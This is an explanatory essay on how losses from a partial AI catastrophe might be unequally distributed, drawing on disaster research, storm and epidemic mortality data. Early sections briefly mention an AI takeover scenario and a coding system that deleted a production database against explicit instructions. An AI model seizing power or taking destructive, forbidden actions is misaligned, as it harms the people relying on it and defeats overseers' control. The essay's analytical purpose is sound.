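# Who bears the losses if a transition to advanced AI goes partially wrong

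## What a partial failure is and how unequal loss is measured

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means AI systems that match or surpass people at most intellectual work. Researchers and governments have described how such systems could cause mass harm by helping someone make a new disease, disabling electricity grids, contributing to a war, destroying the market for human labour, or taking power for themselves. Much of the writing on these dangers is about human extinction, but many of the same events could kill or ruin a large number of people and leave the rest alive. The losses would then probably fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

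A *partial failure* is an outcome in which advanced AI causes large loss of life or livelihood but humanity survives. One example is an epidemic that kills two million people, caused by a virus that someone designed with an AI system's help. Another is a collapse of employment that kills few people directly but leaves hundreds of millions without an income. Neither case requires the AI system to act on its own.

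### Extinction and loss of control

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates recoverable catastrophe from three permanent endpoints. Extinction means no living human remains. Irreversible collapse means survivors can never rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means people lose meaningful influence over the future and every realistic way of regaining it. Under these definitions, a catastrophe that killed billions would not count as extinction if anyone survived.

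Their notation shows how likely outcomes between "no catastrophe" and "the end" can be. Let *p* be the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and *Q* the chance that, given such a catastrophe, humanity avoids all three permanent endpoints. The chance of a catastrophe that ends in one of them is *p* × (1 − *Q*), and the chance of one that doesn't is *p* × *Q*. If *p* were 10% and *Q* were 0.9 (both numbers are invented), these chances would be 1% and 9%. An *extinction-only assessment*, which gives weight only to outcomes in which humanity dies out, would count at most the 1%. Whether only extinction should count is a moral question.

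Permanent loss of human control differs from partial failure because it concerns who makes decisions rather than who dies. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a large, healthy and prosperous population could be permanently disempowered. Without large loss of life or livelihood, that would not be a partial failure. In an *AI takeover*, AI systems seize effectively all power against the intentions of their developers. If they killed a third of humanity in the process and left the rest alive, the result would be both a partial failure and a permanent loss of control.

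Many people also use "loss of control" for much smaller events. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares two official definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies the term whenever humans cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report reserves it for systems outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A coding system that wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions arguably meets the European definition but clearly does not meet the report's. The playbook instead proposes three degrees: "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily; "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and maximally severe, as extinction would be. A bounded loss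 of control with a large toll is a partial failure, but a malicious person could cause the same toll with a system that obeyed every instruction.

### A scale of severity

There is no agreed scale for partial failures or the losses they cause. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, found several competing definitions of the largest risks but none that the field had agreed on. Lawmakers, companies and researchers have still set thresholds, which can be ranked by size to give a usable scale.

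California's threshold for catastrophe is the lowest of those considered here. Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as one where a very large AI model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property loss. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with that law, uses nearly the same figures. The company's own threshold for "severe harm", in its *Preparedness Framework*, starts at thousands of people dead or gravely injured.

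*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a structured survey in which experts answer in rounds) with 272 participants, uses a five-level scale whose top level starts higher still, above one million deaths. That level also includes threats to humanity's existence, so an event that killed two million people would get the same rating as one that left no survivors. Sundaram and Mani put "global catastrophic risk" at the loss of 10% to 25% of the world's population. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also use a threshold of about 10% of humanity, but they count people affected, whether or not they die. By their definition, AI-enabled surveillance of hundreds of millions of people could be a catastrophe even if no one died.

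| Deaths | Threshold at this level | Money loss at the same level |
|---|---|---|
| Tens | SB 53 in AGORA: more than 50 dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion |
| Thousands | "Severe harm" for OpenAI: thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Over 1 million | Top level in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |
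| Over a tenth of humanity (about 800 million) | Global catastrophic risk for Sundaram and Mani | – |

An event in the top row barely counts as a partial failure, since a bad industrial accident can kill fifty people. Every event in the lower rows counts as long as there are survivors.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The terms hazard, exposure and vulnerability, from disaster research, help in asking who would die in such an event. A hazard is an event or process that can do harm, such as a storm, a virus or a cyberattack. *Exposure* (2017), from the United Nations' disaster risk office (UNDRR), defines exposure as the situation of people and assets in hazard-prone areas. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) defines vulnerability as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make people more susceptible to harm. *Understanding disaster risk*, a UNDRR guide on PreventionWeb,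 treats disaster risk as the result of a hazard meeting people and places that are exposed and vulnerable. According to *Exposure*, analysts can estimate the risk in figures by combining the number of people in a hazard-prone area with their vulnerability.

These definitions suit floods and earthquakes, which strike particular places. A computer worm reaches people who run the software it targets, wherever they are. For AI-related hazards, it is therefore simpler to define *exposure* as the share of a group that the hazard reaches, and *vulnerability* as the chance that a person it reaches dies or suffers serious loss.

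Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, carried the three terms into the study of global catastrophe, in work that they first presented in 2016. Their complaint was that the field looked mainly for spectacular hazards that could finish humanity in one blow, and paid too little attention to the weaknesses that turn a smaller shock into a disaster. They wrote risk as a product:

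risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

In one shorthand, "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die", and exposure is where the two meet. An earthquake is a risk only where buildings or institutions stand in an earthquake zone and can fail in a quake of that strength.

Liu and colleagues then sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some, such as the need for food and water, are part of being human. Others come from omission (nobody has invested in alternative foods for a volcanic winter) or from negligence, as when engineers centralise an electricity grid so much that one failure can bring it down. A few are deliberate, as when intelligence services knowingly leave flaws in critical software to use later. Exposure can also be a choice. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions on rebuilding New Orleans and gave people incentives to return, knowing that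 the city remained unsafe.

Liu and colleagues mostly treat humanity as a single exposed group, because they are writing about its survival. But omission, negligence and deliberate choice seldom affect everyone equally, and the same terms can be applied to a class, a country or an age group. They also concede that the terms stop being useful when a hazard is large enough. If a physics experiment made the region of space around the Earth uninhabitable, sea walls and savings would not protect anyone.

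Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, applies the same product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability to claims about AI, and observes that in one common scenario the direct hazard is an engineered virus, which AI makes cheaper or more likely to exist. If that is all AI does, exposure and vulnerability are those of an epidemic, and past epidemics are good evidence about who would die. They are a weaker guide if AI also changes whom the hazard reaches, for instance by letting an attacker pick targets, or if it makes possible something that people could never have done without it. Benthall suspects that this last fear is the real source of the worry about extinction.

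### Deaths by group

For any group *g*, once a hazard has struck:

deaths in group *g* = population × exposure × vulnerability

Dividing by population gives the group's death rate, which is exposure × vulnerability. For two groups, then:

ratio of death rates = ratio of exposures × ratio of vulnerabilities

Suppose a hazard reaches 80% of a rich group and kills 0.5% of those it reaches. It reaches 40% of a poor group and kills 2%. (All the numbers are invented.)

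| Group | Exposure | Vulnerability | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 80% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Poor | 40% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Poor, with lower exposure | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Poor, with lower exposure still | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |

The poor are half as exposed and four times as vulnerable, so their death rate is twice that of the rich. If their exposure falls to 20%, a quarter that of the rich, the rates are equal. Below that, the rich die at the higher rate, even though a poor person exposed to the hazard is still four times as likely to die. In general, the rates are equal when the exposure ratio is the inverse of the vulnerability ratio. A hazard that mainly reaches the rich can therefore cancel or reverse the usual *mortality gradient*, the change in death rates from the most to the least advantaged group, but the difference in exposure has to be large.

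The ratio of the poor's death rate to the rich's also has a ceiling, because no death rate can exceed 100%. If 0.4% of the rich die, the poor could die at up to 250 times that rate. If half of the rich die, the ratio can be at most two, and in an extinction it is one. Death rates can therefore differ most, in relative terms, in failures of low or moderate severity.

The formula is true by definition when it describes a past disaster, but it is harder to use for prediction because exposure and vulnerability affect each other. When a virus reaches many people at once, hospitals fill and each patient's chance of dying rises. Groups also depend on each other. A cyberattack that at first disables only rich countries' banks and ports may leave poor countries short of imported food a month later.

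### Shares of deaths and death rates

News reports often give the share of the dead who came from some group. That share depends on the group's size as well as its members' risk of dying, so the group with the most deaths may not be the one at greatest risk. If the first two rows of the table described nine million rich people and one million poor people, the hazard would kill 36,000 of the rich and 8,000 of the poor. Rich people would make up 82% of the dead, even though a poor person would be twice as likely to die.

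If we reverse the populations, which is closer to the real world, and use the last row for the poor, 4,000 of the one million rich people die and 18,000 of the nine million poor people die. The poor make up 82% of the dead, although each was only half as likely to die as a rich person. Most victims can therefore be poor even when a hazard poses a greater risk to each rich person.

A relief agency needs to know where the 18,000 are, but someone asking whether poverty raised the danger needs the rates, and should compare people of similar age, since rich countries have older populations and older people are more likely to die from many causes. An *aggregate-only assessment* counts total deaths or damage but not who suffers them, so it would report only the totals, 44,000 deaths in the first case and 22,000 in the second.

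### Excess mortality

All of this depends on a count of the dead, and official counts are often too low. An official toll usually includes a death only if a doctor or coroner attributes it to the disaster. That is easy when someone drowns, but much harder when a diabetic dies seven weeks into a blackout because the insulin spoiled. The death certificate may mention only diabetes, and then the death is left out of the toll.

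*Excess mortality* measures a disaster's death toll without requiring anyone to determine the cause of each death. Analysts use earlier years to estimate how many people would have died in the same place and season without the disaster, and subtract that from the number who did die. Suppose a region normally has 1,000 deaths a month. In the three months after a long power failure it has 1,300, 1,200 and 1,100, and doctors attribute 90 deaths to the failure. The excess is 600, more than six times the official figure.

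The method has three weaknesses. It gives a net figure, so if people drive less during a blackout, the lives saved on the roads offset some of the deaths at home. It relies on an estimate of normal deaths, which becomes inaccurate when many residents flee. It also needs a working register of deaths. The poorest places often have the least complete registers, and a disaster may stop registration altogether, so the data can understate the difference in death rates between poor and rich places.

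Comparing groups also requires a separate baseline for each. If a poor group normally has 10 deaths per 1,000 people each year and a rich group has 5, one extra death per 1,000 is a rise of 10% for the poor and 20% for the rich. The added danger is the same, yet a chart of percentage rises would make the rich look worse hit.

### Money, health and political power

Financial losses and deaths often fall on different people, so who appears worst off depends on which is measured. According to PreventionWeb, absolute economic losses from disasters are concentrated in high-income countries, while the human toll falls overwhelmingly on low- and middle-income countries.

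Dollar losses are often used to measure severity in general. Stix and colleagues use economic impact as their proxy because a disaster that affects more people more badly will usually cost more. They accept that the proxy is imperfect and mention measures of health or wellbeing as alternatives. It may be adequate for ranking a regional blackout against a pandemic, but it is poor for comparing people, because the poor own little that can be counted as a loss. If a cyberattack wiped out the savings of a million households with $900 each, the loss would be $900 million, below California's billion-dollar threshold. The destruction of one very expensive data centre could cross that threshold without hurting anyone. A *distributional weight*, a multiplier that makes a given monetary loss count for more when it falls on a poorer person, corrects some of this, but it cannot account for harms the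 dollar figure omits, such as years of illness among survivors.

Losses of political power also need to be measured on their own. The severity scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* has separate columns for physical harm, financial loss, civil rights, democratic norms and privacy, and an event can reach the top level in one column while scoring low in the others. But the columns do not show who lost rights or influence. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number between 0 and 1, and they acknowledge that it also does not show how influence is distributed among people. The number could stay high for humanity as a whole while one country or class held nearly all the influence. People without influence might then struggle to obtain relief for their other losses.

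## Why storms, floods and earthquakes kill the disadvantaged more often

Natural disasters provide the fullest record of events that kill many people but leave most of humanity alive. An AI-related disaster might look nothing like a flood, but this record helps separate how much of a death toll depends on the force of the hazard and how much depends on the people it reaches. Researchers have compared death rates across countries, regions, races and sexes, and in most of these comparisons the less advantaged group dies at a higher rate. The size of the difference is far less certain than its direction.

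### Rich and poor countries

Kahn (2005), in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, compared 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had disasters about as often as poor ones but lost fewer lives. Fewer people also died in democracies and in countries with better institutions (measured, for example, by the rule of law and control of corruption). Tol (2021), in *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters*, lists about eighty studies of what makes societies vulnerable. Poverty is the cause they identify most often, though in three of them its effect changes direction along the income scale.

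*Corruption Kills* (Cevik and Jalles, 2023) compares the magnitude 7 earthquake that killed more than 200,000 people in Haiti in 2010 with earthquakes of about the same magnitude in Mexico and New Zealand, which caused only minor damage and injuries. Wealth and government can't explain all of that difference, because the harm also depends on an earthquake's depth and its distance from a city.

Most of this research relies on one source, the Emergency Events Database (EM-DAT) in Belgium. According to *The Gendered Nature of Natural Disasters* (Neumayer and Plümper, 2007), an event enters the database if it kills at least ten people, affects at least 100, or leads a government to declare an emergency or ask for foreign help. A storm that does little harm to a well-built town is not recorded. Comparing deaths per recorded disaster therefore leaves out the disasters that good protection prevented,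 which probably makes rich countries look less safe than they are.

To avoid this problem, Tol used a second data set, built from the readings of instruments such as seismographs and wind gauges, which also covers events that hurt nobody. When an extreme event struck, richer countries were less likely to report any deaths. Tol concluded that preventing harm mattered more than limiting it once it had begun. In EM-DAT itself, Tol found fewer disasters in richer countries, whereas Kahn had found about as many in richer countries as in poorer ones. The two results are easier to reconcile if an event counts as a disaster partly because people failed to withstand it.

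*Inequality in human development amplifies climate-related disaster risk* (Teber, Sippel and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from weather records. It covered 7,061 floods, storms, droughts and other climate-related disasters between 1990 and 2020. On average, the weather behind a recorded disaster was more extreme in highly developed regions, which suggests that less extreme weather is enough to cause a disaster in poor ones. The study measured health, education and income for regions within countries. Regional figures are useful because a flood rarely covers a whole country, and a good national average can hide a poor province's vulnerability.

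According to Teber and colleagues, a person in one of the least developed regions was 8.2 times as likely to die in a storm as a person in one of the most developed (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 23). The difference is smaller across all disaster types. Regions with low or medium development had 64.7% of the people exposed and 75.3% of the deaths, so their death rate was about 1.7 times that of the other regions. The two ratios don't conflict, because the 8.2 applies only to storms, while the 1.7 also covers disasters such as heat waves and groups moderately developed regions with the least developed.

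### What governments add

Wealth could protect people directly, through the houses and cars they can buy, or indirectly, through what a richer government does for everyone. Economists call a government's ability to raise taxes and provide public goods *state capacity*. Flood defences, building standards and storm warnings all depend on it, because few households could supply them alone.

Tol used tax revenue to test whether state capacity saves lives. In the instrument data, countries that collected more tax relative to the size of their economies were less likely to report deaths after an extreme event. Among events that did kill people, though, countries with a larger public sector lost a greater share of their population. Tol's explanation is that a capable state keeps smaller events from becoming disasters, which leaves only the severe ones in the count. Neither result held in a stricter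 test that compared each country only with itself in other years, although income still mattered. Because tax systems change slowly, tax revenue varied little within each country, so the test can't show whether strong states save lives or whether some older difference between countries explains both the strong state and the low death toll.

Luck can also distort the comparison, since a weak government looks worse than it is if an unusually strong cyclone hits its largest city. Tennant's *Institutions, Poverty, and Tropical Cyclone Mortality* accounts for this by estimating how many people each of more than a thousand cyclones exposed to strong wind and rain between 1979 and 2016. Among storms with similar exposure, fewer people died in countries with more effective national governments. This is probably the best evidence that government matters separately from the weather, although it is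 a correlation.

The evidence on corruption is weaker than its headline number. Cevik and Jalles studied 135 countries from 1980 to 2020 and found more disaster deaths per person where corruption was worse. They put the difference between the most and the least corrupt countries at sixfold. Their own equation implies much less. It relates the logarithm of deaths to a corruption index that runs from 0 to 6, with a coefficient of about 0.02, so a move across the whole scale would change deaths by

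e^(0.02 × 6) − 1 ≈ 13%

They also report that corruption has a significant effect in developing countries but not in advanced ones. But the two coefficients are fairly close (about 0.027 and 0.019), and the second is estimated less precisely. These results don't support a claim that bribery multiplies deaths by six, though it may well put people in buildings that collapse.

### Whether the gap is closing

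*Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards* (Formetta and Feyen, 2019) estimated that the global average death rate from weather disasters fell by a factor of 6.5 between the 1980s and the decade to 2016. The gap between rich and poor countries narrowed over that time but remained considerable. *Declining vulnerability to river floods* (Jongman and colleagues, 2015) found the same narrowing for river floods between 1980 and 2010.

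In the newest figures, from Teber and colleagues, disaster death rates have converged except in the poorest regions. The death rate among exposed people in the median disaster fell by about 70% between 1990 and 2020. Rates in regions with medium and high development are now nearly as low as in the most developed ones. In the least developed regions, the median rate in 2020 was still about 0.05 deaths per 10,000 people exposed, three to five times the rate elsewhere, and for storms it was four to eight times as high. Flood deaths in these regions also fell, by 61%. An earlier study of 913 floods found little progress after 2000. Teber and colleagues suggest that their results differ because their sample is larger, with 3,099 floods since that year.

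The least developed regions accounted for 65% of disaster deaths in 1990 and 15% in 2020. Their share of the people exposed also fell, from over 75% to 14%, largely because regions of India and China developed and moved into higher development groups. That development made hundreds of millions of people safer, but the people still in the least developed group, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, have gained much less than the drop in the group's share of deaths suggests.

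The geophysicist B. B. Cael analysed nearly 2,000 of the deadliest floods, storms and temperature extremes since 1988. The University of Chicago's *What decades of data reveal about climate disaster deaths* (2025) summarises the results. Floods and storms in Asia became rarer and less deadly, which Cael attributes mainly to lower vulnerability. By a conservative estimate, this change saved about 350,000 lives. Deadly floods and storms became more frequent in Africa, mainly because exposure grew as more people came to live where floods occur.

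### Deaths in the years after a storm

These comparisons all use deaths that officials linked to a disaster. *Mortality caused by tropical cyclones in the United States* (Young and Hsiang, 2024) also looks for the deaths that officials miss. It covers the 501 hurricanes and tropical storms that affected the mainland US coast between 1930 and 2015. Official reports give an average of 24 deaths per storm, while Young and Hsiang estimate 7,000 to 11,000, spread over more than fourteen years after each storm.

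Young and Hsiang's figure is an estimate of excess mortality. They reconstructed the wind that each storm brought to each state and compared the state's monthly death rate before and after. They controlled for lasting differences between states, the seasons, each state's long-run trends, temperature, and anything that affected the whole country in a given month, such as influenza. Because the path and timing of a storm are close to random, the storms are the likely cause of any rise in death rates that remains.

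Storms overlap, however, and a state such as Florida may still be suffering from several old ones when the next arrives. Young and Hsiang separated them with deconvolution, a technique from signal processing. It assumes that every storm produces the same pattern of extra deaths over time, scaled by wind speed, and searches for the pattern that best reproduces the whole record. For storms that hit a state in months *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, with wind speeds *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, the extra death rate in month *t* is

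excess(*t*) = *w*₁ × *r*(*t* − *s*₁) + *w*₂ × *r*(*t* − *s*₂) + …

where *r*(*k*) is the extra death rate *k* months after a storm with a wind speed of one metre per second. In their estimate, *r* rises for almost six years and then declines, reaching zero after 172 months.

Added up over those months, *r* comes to 5.37 deaths per 100,000 people for each metre per second of wind. A death that a storm hastened by only a few months cancels out of this sum. The average storm brought a state winds of 6.9 metres per second, averaged over its whole area, which gives 37 deaths per 100,000. In a state of ten million people, that would be about 3,700 deaths, or 22 a month, which would go unnoticed where thousands of people die every month.

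The rate of extra deaths varies widely by age. For each metre per second of wind, Young and Hsiang estimate 49.8 extra deaths per 100,000 infants, 22.8 per 100,000 people aged 65 and over, and 2.5 per 100,000 people aged 1 to 44. Infants make up 14% of the extra deaths because there are few of them, while people aged 65 and over make up 46%.

Black Americans are both more vulnerable to storms than white Americans and more exposed to them. In the same storm, they had 13.5 extra deaths per 100,000 people for each metre per second of wind speed, compared with 4.2 for white Americans. They are also more likely to live in the Southeast, where storms are common. Because of these two differences, past storms account for an estimated 15.6% of all deaths among Black Americans and 3.1% among white Americans, although most of the people killed by the storms were white.

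Young and Hsiang write that they first suspected calculation errors. If their estimates are right, tropical storms cause 3% to 5% of all deaths in the mainland United States, 13% of those in Florida and a quarter of those among infants. A critic could doubt these estimates on several grounds. The monthly effect is small, and the method must separate it from everything else that changed in a state over fifteen years. If some other slow misfortune happened to follow storms in hurricane-prone states, and the trend terms did not absorb it, the method would count the resulting deaths as storm deaths. Nearly all the extra infant deaths came more than 21 months after the storm, among children not yet conceived when it struck, so the storm must have harmed them through their parents' health or income or through local services. Young and Hsiang propose several such routes but do not test them. Most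 of the extra deaths also fall into a residual category of causes that includes diabetes, suicide and sudden infant death, which does little to help identify the mechanism.

The researchers checked whether their method would attribute deaths to storms that had not caused them. When they shuffled the storms randomly between months and states and reran the analysis, the effect disappeared. Simpler versions of the model failed at least one of these tests, which favours the full version but also suggests that the result depends on modelling choices. The 95% interval for the main estimate is wide, from about 1.8 to 9.0 deaths per 100,000. Even a third of the estimated toll, however, would be some 2,400 deaths per storm, a hundred times the official average. Other evidence also makes a much larger toll than the official one plausible, since one study of Hurricane Maria found about 3,000 excess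 deaths within three months that official counts had missed. The exact multiple is less certain, as are the percentages for each group.

### Women and men

Counts of disaster deaths by sex are rare, so Neumayer and Plümper inferred the difference between women's and men's deaths from life expectancy. In up to 141 countries between 1981 and 2002, the ratio of women's to men's life expectancy fell in years with many disaster deaths, and it fell further when the disasters were worse. This means disasters killed more women than men, or killed women at younger ages, but the method can't distinguish between the two.

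The effect depended on women's status, which they scored from 0 to 6 by adding together ratings of economic rights (such as equal pay) and social rights (such as inheritance and divorce). In their main model, the effect of one disaster death per thousand people on the life expectancy ratio is proportional to

−0.73 + 0.365 × rights score

The effect of disasters on women is worst at a score of zero and disappears at a score of two. Inheritance law does not change women's bodies, so if the underlying result holds, it is good evidence that social conditions account for most of the difference.

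The result is less secure than its frequent citation suggests. Three disasters account for almost half the deaths in the data: the 1984 droughts in Ethiopia and Sudan and the 1991 flood in Bangladesh. When Neumayer and Plümper left out droughts and famines, the estimates kept their signs but lost statistical significance. They also re-estimated the model on a thousand random resamples of the data to check whether a few extreme cases drove the result, and concluded that it held. However, the confidence intervals they printed for both main estimates include zero. Life expectancy figures are also partly projections in countries that hold a census only every ten years. There is therefore reasonable evidence that women are at a disadvantage in droughts and famines where their status is low, but the evidence for storms and earthquakes comes mainly from single events.

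Whether more men or more women die varies by disaster. In the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, 1.5 times as many women as men died, in part because many elderly women lived alone in poor districts where the damage was worst. Among the Hurricane Katrina victims whom Louisiana identified, the numbers of men and women were about equal. Lightning, thunderstorms and flash floods in the United States kill more men, who spend more time outdoors and take more risks.

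### How disadvantage turns into death

Much of the danger exists before the hazard arrives. Poor families often live on flood plains or unstable slopes because the land is cheap. They also can't afford houses that withstand shaking, and collapsing buildings are by far the main cause of death in earthquakes. Where men work in solid factories and women work in weak houses, a daytime earthquake kills more women. In parts of India, men have also survived night-time earthquakes more often than women because the men sleep outside or on the roof in hot weather.

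People can leave a dangerous house if they are warned in time. UNDRR's *Annual Report 2025* puts disaster mortality six times lower in countries with comprehensive early warning systems. These countries also tend to have better governments, as the report notes, so early warnings can't account for the whole difference. According to UN DESA's *From Risk to Resilience*, fewer than half of the least developed countries have a warning system that covers several kinds of hazard.

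A warning does little to help people who can't act on it. Neumayer and Plümper collected examples from the 1991 cyclone in Bangladesh and the 2004 tsunami in the Indian Ocean. Custom kept many rural women in Bangladesh in the family compound, where news of the flood reached them late, and a woman might need a male relative's consent to leave. A sari also makes it hard to run or swim. In Sri Lanka, the children who learned to swim and climb trees were mostly boys. Women were also more likely than men to have to carry children and old people. One father in the 1991 cyclone, unable to hold on to both his children, let go of his daughter because his son had to continue the family line.

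Survivors then need clean water, food and medical care. Damage to clinics reduces care in childbirth, and more mothers and infants die. Relief can repeat the existing order of who eats first, particularly if it passes through influential local men. In one camp in Bangladesh for refugees from Burma, girls under one died at twice the rate of boys, and females over five died at 3.5 times the rate of males. Those refugees had fled partly because of war, but people who flee a flood may face similar conditions.

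Money affects how long the danger lasts. In rich economies, Tol writes, insurance, savings, government funds and bank loans pay for rebuilding. In poor ones, people depend on relatives, informal networks and charity, and recovery takes longer. Some livelihoods do not return. A banana plantation takes several years to grow back, and by then its buyers may have signed contracts elsewhere. Lack of money can also prolong the danger for individual households in rich countries. A retired couple may spend its savings on a new roof and then put off seeing a doctor, which is one of the explanations Young and Hsiang suggest for the delayed deaths they report.

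Bangladesh shows that a poor country can reduce its disaster deaths. Disasters killed 149,225 people there between 1981 and 2002 in the data that Neumayer and Plümper used, more than in any other country except Ethiopia and Sudan. The country has since invested in early warning and local preparation. *Where are People Dying in Disasters, and Where is it Being Studied?* lists its raised concrete cyclone shelters among the measures that have worked. Before Cyclone Amphan struck in 2020, the authorities evacuated millions of people. *Peace and good institutions save lives from floods*, published by the Oslo peace research institute PRIO, puts the death toll at a fraction of that in comparable earlier floods. It contrasts this with Cyclone Nargis in Myanmar in 2008, when the military government obstructed foreign aid and relief passed over poor and ethnic minority communities.

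Shelters and warnings do not remove the hazard, but they protected people on the Bangladeshi coast, most of whom could not have bought protection for themselves. Part of the improvement must come from economic growth, better roads and mobile phones, and the comparison with Myanmar can't separate their effects from those of the government's efforts. Still, growth alone seems unlikely to have moved millions of people in time.

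### When advantages protect people

In *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease*, the sociologists Link and Phelan (1995) gave a reason to expect that better housing alone would not stop disasters from killing disadvantaged people more often. They thought that epidemiologists paid too much attention to immediate risks such as diet and cholesterol and too little to the social conditions behind them. Rich people have outlived poor people even as the main causes of death have changed radically. *Social conditions as fundamental causes of health inequalities* (2010) explains that this would happen if advantaged people have resources that protect them against almost any danger, such as money, knowledge, prestige, power and useful social connections. When one danger disappears, people use the same resources against the next. Link and Phelan call social conditions of this kind a *fundamental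 cause*.

The theory is testable. Resources can only help against a death that somebody knows how to avoid, so the gap in death rates between rich and poor should be large for preventable causes and small for causes that nobody can do much about. There would be less reason to expect this pattern if the rich lived longer simply because healthy people tend to become rich, or because the rich were born with stronger bodies.

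Phelan, Link and colleagues (2004), in *"Fundamental Causes" of Social Inequalities in Mortality*, tested this theory on 370,930 Americans who had answered a national survey and whose deaths researchers then tracked for nine years. Social position was more strongly related to death from more preventable causes than from less preventable ones, as the theory predicts. The test depends on how one sorts the causes, and preventability changes as medicine improves. It also concerns ordinary deaths, so applying it to catastrophes is an extrapolation.

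The extrapolation fits storms fairly well. Forecasts, strong buildings and evacuation can prevent most storm deaths, and storms have one of the steepest gradients in the data of Teber and colleagues. It also suggests asking, of any hazard from advanced AI, whether money, information or connections could get a person out of its way. A hazard that nobody knew how to escape would kill rich and poor at similar rates at first. Once some protection existed but was scarce, a gradient should appear, because advantaged people would usually get it first. Measures that cover everyone without requiring much money or knowledge, such as public shelters, should keep the gradient small.

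Heat waves are an apparent exception. Teber and colleagues found lower death rates from extreme temperatures in less developed regions, and Tol found that, among heat waves that killed anyone, those in richer countries killed a larger share of the population. Air conditioning and prompt care can prevent many heat deaths, so poorer people should be much more likely to die. Undercounting may explain the discrepancy, since few countries can identify heat deaths in their records, and Tol suspects a reporting problem. Heat and cold waves also made up only 5.5% of the events that Teber and colleagues studied. Richer countries also have more old people, who are the most likely to die from heat. Studies within China and East Asia that Tol lists do find that poorer people are more vulnerable to heat, as expected.

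Disadvantage doesn't easily explain why more men than women die in American flash floods. American men have, on average, more money and power than women, and staying off a flooded road takes little of either. Some people drive into floodwater even though they have the means to avoid it, so their resources don't protect them.

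## Epidemics, and an outbreak made with AI help

Unlike a storm, a virus can reach almost every country within months because infected people carry it. Living in a safe place offers little protection, so differences in death rates depend more on age, medical care and whether people can keep away from each other. Past epidemics are the best guide to one that AI helped cause, but the link between poverty and death is less consistent in epidemics than in storms. Influenza in 1918 killed far more people in poor places, but COVID-19 appears to have killed a smaller share of the population in the poorest countries than in the richest. Historians still disagree about whether plague spared the wealthy.

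### Influenza in 1918

Few countries kept reliable counts of deaths in 1918, so *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality* (Murray, Lopez and colleagues, 2006) calculated excess mortality only for places with good death registers. These were 27 countries, 24 US states and 9 Indian provinces, according to *Study: 1918-like pandemic now would kill 62 million* (CIDRAP News, 2006). The pandemic killed 0.25% of the population in Wisconsin and 7.8% in the Central Provinces and Berar, in British India, a 31-fold difference.

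Income explained about half of the variation between places. Where income was 10% higher, mortality was 9% to 10% lower, which means that the two were roughly inversely proportional:

mortality ≈ constant ÷ income per person

In the 1918 influenza pandemic, a place with twice the income of another would have had about half the death rate. Latitude made no significant difference. Doctors had no effective drug or vaccine against influenza, so higher income must have protected people in other ways. Murray and colleagues suggest that the gap came from differences in nutrition, other illnesses, conditions in poor communities and basic supportive care.

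They then used the relationship to estimate that a similar pandemic in 2004 would have killed 62 million people, with a range of 51 to 81 million, and that 96% of the deaths would have been in developing countries. About 85% of the world's people lived in those countries, so a person there would have been roughly four times as likely to die as a person in a rich country.

Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, thought the projection might be too optimistic. In a commentary that CIDRAP News summarises, he pointed out that nobody knew how pandemic influenza would affect the 35 million people then living with HIV. He also objected to the income assumption, which implied that a rich country would now suffer only a third of its 1918 death rate. The method gave 297,000 deaths for the United States, while the US government's own estimate for a pandemic of that severity was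 1.9 million.

Murray and colleagues compared richer and poorer places at one time, then applied the result to places that had grown richer over 86 years. Wisconsin may have been safer than Berar for reasons that economic growth does not reproduce, in which case the estimates for countries that have grown richer are too low. Many developing countries had also grown since 1918, so Ferguson's objection is a better reason to think the total too low than to think that most of the dead would be in rich countries.

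Differences within countries were much smaller than the 31-fold spread between them. More recent research has found higher mortality among the poor, although writers between 1970 and 2000 held that the 1918 pandemic infected and killed all classes equally, according to *1918 pandemic morbidity*. In one Norwegian study in the review *Health disparities in past influenza pandemics*, the death rate was 49% higher in the most deprived class than in the most advantaged. US cities with the highest share of illiterate residents had about 21 more excess deaths per 10,000 people than those with the lowest.

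But the poor did not always die more often. In the autumn of 1918, Black Americans had a lower death rate from influenza than white Americans, although a Black person who fell ill was more likely to die. Økland and Mamelund (2019) reviewed the evidence for this reversal in *Race and 1918 Influenza Pandemic in the United States*. The historian Alfred Crosby had suggested that more Black Americans caught a mild form of the disease in the spring and summer, leaving them partly immune. If so, this immunity kept enough of them from falling ill in the autumn to outweigh their higher risk of dying once ill. *1918 pandemic morbidity* reports a similar sequence for illness by class, in which the first wave hit the poor and the second hit the rich.

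### COVID-19 in young and old populations

COVID-19 fits less well with the view that poor countries suffer most, because it was much more dangerous to old people, and poor countries have few people over 80. Its *infection fatality rate*, the share of infected people who die, was far below 1% for healthy adults under 50 and several per cent or more for people over 80.

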